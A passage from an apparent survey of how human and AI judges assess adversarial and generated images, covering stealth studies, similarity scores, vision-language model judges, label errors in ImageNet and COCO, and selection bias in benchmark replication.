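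A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them picked only the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one video. The warning evidently didn't make the fake obvious, but the experiment can't show how much it changed people's suspicion, because the warned group also answered a different question and no warned group watched only genuine videos.

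In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the content of two Reddit posts for some participants and warned some of possible changes, with one group for each of the four combinations. Neither the replacement nor the warning had a significant effect on what 219 people reported noticing. The replacements were ordinary Reddit posts, so the result is weak evidence about attacked images, but researchers could use the same four groups to test whether a warning changes what people notice in altered stop signs.

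Asking viewers whether a video is altered can itself make them suspicious. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) put this question to viewers. For an unaltered video, 14% said yes and only 47% said no. For a video with synthetic pictures and narration, 54% said yes.

Training can also raise suspicion. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short lesson helped people identify synthetic faces but made them worse at accepting real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), by contrast, training improved analysts' ability to tell generated images from real ones (d′ rose by 0.36) without significantly changing how readily they called an image generated.

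Most people who encounter an attack on the road have not been warned to look for one. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tests an attack that lets sunlight through slits so that bright stripes on the road look like lane markings to a car. People watched simulated driving videos and could flag anything abnormal. On a clear day, they missed the stripes in 80% of trials, and they raised an alarm in 14% of trials with no attack. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.24. Because d′ measures how well people detect the attack separately from how readily they flag things, a value this low means the stripes were hard to tell from ordinary light.

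Ma and colleagues asked people whether each generated sign image was likely to appear in daily life, to try to avoid arousing suspicion. People said yes for 41% of DiffSign's images, 63% of the NDDA-style signs with the word "STOP" and 18% of those without it. This is a better question for unsuspecting viewers than "Is this an attack?", but the published results don't include ordinary stop signs, so we can't tell from them how much of the doubt the attack caused.

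## Can similarity scores or AI models replace human judges?

Similarity scores can replace human judges only when an attack makes small changes to an existing image. AI models that answer questions about images can be used more widely because they don't need an original for comparison, but they may share the weaknesses of the model under test and so miss its errors.

### What the scores measure

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and i an index over all their pixel values. The L2 distance is

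‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The L2 distance squares each change, which gives large changes extra weight. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. Neither distance depends on where in the picture the changes are. Moving some noise from a clear sky to a hedge leaves both the same, although people would find the noise harder to see in the hedge.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches at the same position in the two images and averages the results, so identical images score 1. Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so identical images score 0. Its developers weighted these differences to fit people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to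 an original.

### How closely they follow human verdicts

Liu and colleagues calculated 24 scores for the attacks, using 1,000 altered images per attack and dataset. They compared the scores with how often people flagged each attack. A rank correlation of 1 means the attacks have the same order when ranked by score as when ranked by how often people flagged them, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. In the table, a positive number means people flagged an attack more often when the score showed a larger change.

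| Score | Original alongside | Three sample images | No reference | Noise attacks only, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When the original image was shown alongside, 11 of the 24 scores had correlations above 0.7 with human judgments, and the best two reached 0.82. When the original was not shown, LPIPS had the highest correlation, at 0.59.

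Similarity scores measure how much a picture has changed from its original, which is roughly what people judge when they can see the original. Without it, they judge whether the picture looks ordinary. The Instagram-style filter has an L2 score of 1.04, the largest of any attack in the study and nearly seven times the average for the backdoor attacks that add noise. Yet people who couldn't see the original mostly missed the filter but flagged roughly 70% to 80% of the noisy pictures.

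The correlations are high again within the noise-based attacks, probably because noise looks wrong whether or not the original is there, and more of it looks worse. But there are only twelve of these attacks. If each counts once, the true correlation behind a measured 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

L-infinity fails even here, because half of the twelve attacks used the same limit of 8 brightness steps and so have practically the same L-infinity score, despite differing in how visible they are. This is a problem because L-infinity is a very common way to limit an attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that a limit of 8 is too high for the noise to go unnoticed. They recommend some of the other scores as a substitute for a user study, but only for noise attacks.

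An image generated from a prompt has no original to serve as x in the formula. Its distance from some other picture mostly reflects differences in layout. The scores are more meaningful for a series like those in CNS-Bench, where the same fox appears with more and more snow. Even there, the distance measures how much the picture has changed, not whether people can still see the fox.

### A score trained on human ratings

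Another approach is to train a model to predict people's ratings from the picture alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings in the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, described in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*. They had surveyed 48 attacks on real-world objects and found that 20 of the papers called their attack natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim.

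The team rendered cars in a driving simulator, varying the lighting, background, distance and angle. Each car was clean, had harmless paintwork or carried one of five published attack patterns. The 126 participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each of the 2,688 images.

Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. One of the five attacks, AdvCam, did well in the study by Duan and colleagues, but that study had no result for unaltered photographs, so it couldn't have shown such a gap. Li and colleagues also had to recreate the AdvCam pattern and put it on a car, so the two results don't contradict each other.

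AdvCam looked less natural than a rival attack overall, but more natural from 10 metres away and from some angles. A study that used a single viewpoint could therefore have ranked either attack as more natural.

Existing scores predicted the ratings poorly. SSIM did best, with a rank correlation of 0.46, while LPIPS had 0.11. Eight methods that rate a picture without comparing it to an original, none of them trained on PAN, ranged from −0.07 to 0.27. Li and colleagues' model, DPA, reached 0.75 after training on PAN. It predicts how ratings are spread across the five levels, and its training encourages it to rely on the parts of the picture that people looked at.

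Most of the improvement came from training on PAN's human ratings. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached a correlation of 0.69 when trained on PAN, compared with 0.11 when trained on other data. DPA's special design added only about 0.06 to the 0.69. On 504 real photographs, DPA's correlation fell to 0.43 and ResNet-50's to 0.29. A score for generated stop signs would therefore probably need its own human ratings, and perhaps new ones whenever the generator changed.

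Some later attack papers still use their own measures of naturalness. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) used 32 human judges, 17 of them with a background in computer vision, while Xing and colleagues used a language model.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words, so researchers can ask it the same questions as people. Studies usually report its agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

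κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, study whether image generators wrongly depict things that a prompt mentions, a question close to the one in NDDA. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one generator put a tiger on the team's emblem. Claude Opus 5 agreed with people at κ = 0.70 on whether such an error had occurred, and people agreed with each other at 0.68. By this measure the model looks as good as another person, although it answered a yes-or-no question and the people chose among five labels.

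An AI judge's agreement with people can vary with the generator that made the images. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), two people who scored generated images agreed with each other at 0.85, while Qwen3-VL agreed with them at 0.76 and Gemini-3-Pro at 0.71. Gemini's agreement was 0.84 on images from Google's own generator but 0.58 on images from FLUX.2, another company's generator. Qwen's was about 0.75 on both, so the FLUX.2 images were probably not just harder to judge. If a benchmark's benign and attacked images come from different generators, a judge like Gemini could produce a spurious difference between their scores.

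The choice of model also matters. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four models on 2,400 images with human labels and found agreement ranging from κ = 0.47 to 0.81. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a model and people agreed in 66.5% of cases on whether a generated image was correct. Chance agreement was near 50%, which gives a κ of only about 0.33.

CLIP can be a cheaper judge than people, scoring how well a picture matches its prompt, but Huang and colleagues found that this score favors pictures with the errors they were studying. The same could happen with NDDA. If the prompt specifies a blue stop sign and the generator draws an ordinary one, the picture still matches most of the prompt.

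Planted errors are a stricter test than average agreement. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) edited generated images to add specific mistakes, such as a dog in place of a cat or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that each edit deserved a lower score. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, missed more than half of the mistakes in some conditions. Sometimes a model described the mistake in its explanation but didn't lower the score. The models did best when they compared the edited image with the unedited one and worst when they scored one image alone, as they would usually have to with a prompt-generated test image.

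Models may be better at judging what a picture shows than whether it looks natural. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that models did well at checking whether the requested elements were correctly combined but were far worse than people at spotting incorrect anatomy. The models' overall ratings resembled people's, so comparing only those ratings would not have revealed this weakness.

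A test of stealth must also measure what people notice, so a model that detects more than people do is as unsuitable a judge as one that detects less. *DiffuSyn Bench* (Zhou and Hong, 2024) found that people could tell AI-generated images from human-made ones 88% of the time, while the best of five models managed 66%. By 2026, the best models had overtaken young adults at a similar task, according to the study of generated portraits mentioned earlier. An attack could therefore pass or fail depending on the year of the model used to judge it, even though it looks the same to people.

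A model's false-alarm rate matters as much as a person's. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into pictures and asked both people and GPT-4o to pick out the manipulated images. GPT-4o flagged slightly more of the altered pictures than people did, but it flagged the originals nearly as often, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

### When the judge and the tested model make the same mistakes

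Suppose 1,000 generated images all show a stop sign, and a detector misses 100 of them. A vision-language model checks the labels and wrongly rejects 50 as showing no stop sign, so 950 remain.

- If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it removes about 5 of the 100 missed signs. The measured error rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%, which is correct.
- If all 50 of its mistakes are on signs that the detector also missed, only 50 errors remain. The measured rate is about 5%, half the true one.

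The judge is right about 95% of the images in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers would need to measure how often it agrees with people on the images that the tested model gets wrong. The risk should be greatest for benchmarks like ImageNet-D, which consist entirely of images that several models got wrong. False-object errors can go uncounted in the same way, when the judge and the detector both report a stop sign that people don't see.

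Leading models still make visual mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 73% of their wrong answers were in visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

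The 73% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show that models often get pictures wrong. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed. Still, the result suggests that when a strong model fails at something easy, it is often because it misperceives the picture. The top five models also averaged only 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. A single answer from a model judge is therefore less dependable than the model's average score suggests.

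Using a judge from another company helps avoid shared mistakes. *VRIQ* (2026) did this when checking written descriptions of images, because its first judge came from the same family as the model that had drafted the reference answers. But models from all families share some weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 62% of the counting questions and 25% of the contour-recognition questions went unsolved by every model in an early round of tests. Contours matter here because people recognise a stop sign partly by its outline. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers to visual questions by cause, and in 20% of them the model had misidentified an object, a person or someone's role.

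Human labels for NDDA's main stop-sign images would be cheap, so there is little reason to use a model instead. For the full release, a model could label everything first and leave the doubtful cases to people. People would need to check a random sample of the images on which the model and the detector agree, as well as those on which they disagree, because both can make the same mistake.

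## When is human judgement itself an unsound reference?

Human answers can be wrong, noisy or divided, and the changes that fool a network can push people towards the same wrong answer. People are still a usable reference, but these problems limit what a majority vote can settle, especially now that the best classifiers make about as many errors as the labels contain.

### Adversarial changes also affect people

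Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool networks also mislead people who see an image only briefly. They altered photographs so that ten networks would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons.

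A change this large could cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same pattern upside down, which kept its strength but hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment again, with an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a cat-or-dog session. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, so the change had pushed them towards a particular answer.

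Elsayed and colleagues could call these answers mistakes because they took the label of the unaltered photograph as correct, rather than whatever people say. If the correct answer were whatever people say, a model would err when its answer f(x) differed from the human answer h(x). People would err only when h(x) ≠ h(x), which is never true, so nobody could ever fool them. Elsayed and colleagues argued that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original object. Fooling unhurried people would require a "better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

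Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. Participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked, and might be asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In three such experiments, each with about 390 people, participants' choices matched the networks' choices roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one of the experiments, they matched 52% of the time (d = 0.18) even with a change of only 2 brightness steps. A network that had played no part in making the images matched those choices 85.3% of the time.

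When people must choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, a very faint cue can decide the answer because neither looks like one. People made relatively few errors when they classified altered images one at a time, even with changes of 16 steps. Changes this small therefore pose little risk to a benchmark that relies on people to identify what an image shows. Larger changes are more concerning. With 32-step changes and no time limit, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may simply have covered parts of the animal.

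Human judgements also depend on which answers people can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can work out which label a network gives to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with the network, and that agreement dropped to near chance after controlling for factors such as the choice of images and response options. Adding judges would not remove a bias they all share. Giving them more time and a fuller list of answers probably helps more.

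### Real test sets contain many wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged examples whose labels had a low probability according to a trained model. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. If fewer than three workers agreed with the original label, it counted as an error. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

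This method misses every error that the program doesn't flag, so experts also checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and found problems with 16% of the labels.

Other researchers have relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet images used for testing. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had people judge labels that several models had proposed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two sets of labels.

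| Check of ImageNet's labels | Share of original labels with a problem |
|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with the expert review | about 20% |
| Beyer and colleagues, as counted by Guo | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | about 12% |

The 20% is high partly because it includes images whose original label is right but incomplete. These make up more than half of the problems experts found among the unflagged images. Leaving out the images that fit both labels lowers the estimate to roughly 10%, close to the figure from Volkov and colleagues. The corrected labels are also open to dispute, since Guo found that the two full relabellings disagree for 14% of images on whether the original label is right.

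The best classifiers now make about as many errors as the labels contain. Volkov and colleagues tested the classifier EVA-02 on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. Its error rate was 8.7% against the original labels, but according to the new annotations, 8.6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with all the wrong labels, so its measured error rate would be at least 8.6%. The original labels can therefore hardly distinguish EVA-02 from a perfect classifier, although EVA-02 still gets 8.6% of the images wrong under the new labels. Correcting the labels turned at least 1,390 of its apparent errors into right answers and about as many of its apparent right answers into errors.

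In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every prediction marked wrong for a few top models on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image, and found that nearly half were correct.

Label errors matter less when models do badly. CLIP ViT-B/16 got 78% of ImageNet-D wrong, and wrong labels can't explain most of that if people accept about nine in ten of the images. Wrong labels could explain more if the human check missed many of them, because mining for images that models get wrong also collects mislabelled ones. Of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. In CNS-Bench, 1% of the images are out of class, which is small even compared with ConvNeXt-B's 7% error rate on images without added snow or any other shift.

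For detectors, the usual problem is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that the original annotators had missed 13.1% of the visible objects in COCO. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the figure was 41.5%, though this includes areas that the annotators had deliberately marked to be ignored. If a detector reports an unlabelled car, the benchmark counts it as a false detection, though people looking at the picture would not. With the fuller KITTI labels, the score of the detector Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The score of RT-DETR, which had been trained on KITTI's own labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3, probably in part because it had learned to leave out the objects those labels omit.

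People found most of these errors, so the evidence largely supports slower and better-informed human judgement. Models can help by suggesting answers. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier test in which annotators looked again at difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. They adopted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

Label errors also affect rankings less than scores. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing label errors hardly changed the order of 34 ImageNet classifiers, but the order changed drastically on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have learned the systematic errors in the labels.

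### A noisy vote biases the selection

Human votes can also distort a benchmark when researchers use them to choose its images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the steps used to build the original. To make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, they matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image when asked which ones show a given class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photographs had to come from that range. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set.

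Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this gap to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a rough estimate. People had already filtered ImageNet's photographs, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and were probably worse on average. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new candidate than for an ImageNet photograph.

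Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. For example, suppose every image is either clear or doubtful, and each worker selects a clear image with 90% probability and a doubtful one with 50% probability. The old set has 800 clear and 200 doubtful images, and the new pool has 200 clear and 800 doubtful ones. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers match images that exactly eight workers selected.

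| | Clear images with 8 votes | Doubtful images with 8 votes | Measured frequency | Expected frequency with new workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 155 | 9 | 80% | 88% |
| New pool | 39 | 35 | 80% | 71% |

The two groups match on the first vote but differ by 17 points on the second. A classifier that is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of doubtful ones would score 88% on the old group and 76% on the new one, even though its accuracy on each kind of image is the same in both.

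Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2 in the first measurement, and 85.2% and 80.7% in theirs. They also changed some details to improve the quality of the answers, which may be why both figures rose, but workers couldn't tell which set an image came from.

The average accuracy gap was 11.7 points before any correction. Reweighting the new set by the fresh votes reduced it to 5.7 points. Engstrom and colleagues also modelled the noise that remains even with 40 votes, which reduced the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

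They also derive a simple formula for how quickly extra workers help. Under convenient assumptions about the two distributions of selection frequency, a matched set behaves like a mixture:

matched set = n/(n + k) · target + k/(n + k) · candidate pool.

Here n is the number of workers per image, and k depends on the shape of the distributions. With k = 4, using ten workers per image produces a set that is 71% like the target, and using 40 produces one that is 91% like it.

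The same bias can affect generated images. Suppose a team keeps every image that at least eight of ten people recognise, then reports the average of those votes as the set's human recognition rate. That rate will be too high, because the selection favours images that more people recognised by chance. The team can avoid this by asking different people about the finished set, as Dünkel and colleagues did when they checked 300 images from CNS-Bench.

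### Some images have no single right answer

People can disagree about the right label for an image even when their votes are measured perfectly. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) relabelled 25,200 test photographs of activities and found an average of 4.74 suitable verbs per image. Scoring a model against only one verb per image would count many reasonable answers as errors.

A soft label records the share of people who gave each answer. If six of ten people say an image shows a stop sign, its soft label is 60% "stop sign" and 40% "no stop sign", whereas a majority vote would record only "stop sign". *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) provides soft labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, based on about 50 answers per image. Most of these images are not seriously disputed, since the most common answer differs from the official label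 for only 0.8% of them.

Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 answers for each object and compared them with the detectors' probabilities. One of their measures is

distance = ½ · Σ_c |p_c − q_c|,

where p_c is the share of people who choose class c, and q_c is the probability that the model gives it. For the 60/40 stop sign, a model that gives "stop sign" 60% has a distance of 0, and one that gives it 95% has a distance of 0.35. A majority vote would count both as correct. For the COCO objects that detectors found, the average distance ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the detector. The standard detection score was unrelated to this distance, so it shows nothing about whether a detector is uncertain where people are.

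A soft label doesn't show why people disagree. A 60/40 split can mean that everybody hesitated, or that one group was sure of one answer and another group was sure of the other. A red octagon that reads "hello" could divide people in the second way. Researchers can find out which happened by publishing the answers separately for groups that might differ, such as drivers and non-drivers.

Lack of knowledge is the clearest reason for disagreement. Volkov and colleagues found a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that was actually a sidewinder, and confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species look nearly identical to most people, so asking more of them would probably not have corrected the label. A generated image can't be traced to a biologist, and the snake in it belongs to no species, so one can only ask whether an expert would accept it as a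 sidewinder.

There is much less evidence on how people's country affects their judgement. All the annotators on that project had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues warn that they may have misunderstood classes such as "abaya", a robe worn mainly in the Middle East, but did not measure how often this happened. The NDDA participants were all English speakers in the United States, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with people who grew up with other stop signs.

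The way a task is set up also affects people's answers. Penquitt and colleagues normally showed annotators a suggested class for each object, but collected answers without the suggestion for a small set of objects. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggestion raised the share of answers naming that class by 16.8 percentage points, while in KITTI it had no such effect. The questions in ImageNet-D and NDDA named the object, so they may have encouraged people to say "yes". Instructions also matter. Estimates of how many ImageNet pictures have more than one valid label range from 11% to 33%, depending partly on how small an object can be and still count.

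### What people still judge well

People remain very good at catching gross generation failures. If the prompt asks for a ladle and the generator draws a bowl, anyone can see the error without expert knowledge or a soft label. People can also still find real faults in strong classifiers. Vasudevan and colleagues judged 40% of the mistakes they reviewed to be obviously wrong.

Human answers are the right standard when the question is about people. An expert can correct a crowd about the species of a snake, but not about whether the crowd noticed anything odd in a picture. A stealth study should measure, among other things, whether a subtle change sways people. For such questions, the judges and viewing conditions have to resemble the real situation. A brief look may be the right test of what a driver notices when passing a sign, even though it is a poor way to establish what an image shows.
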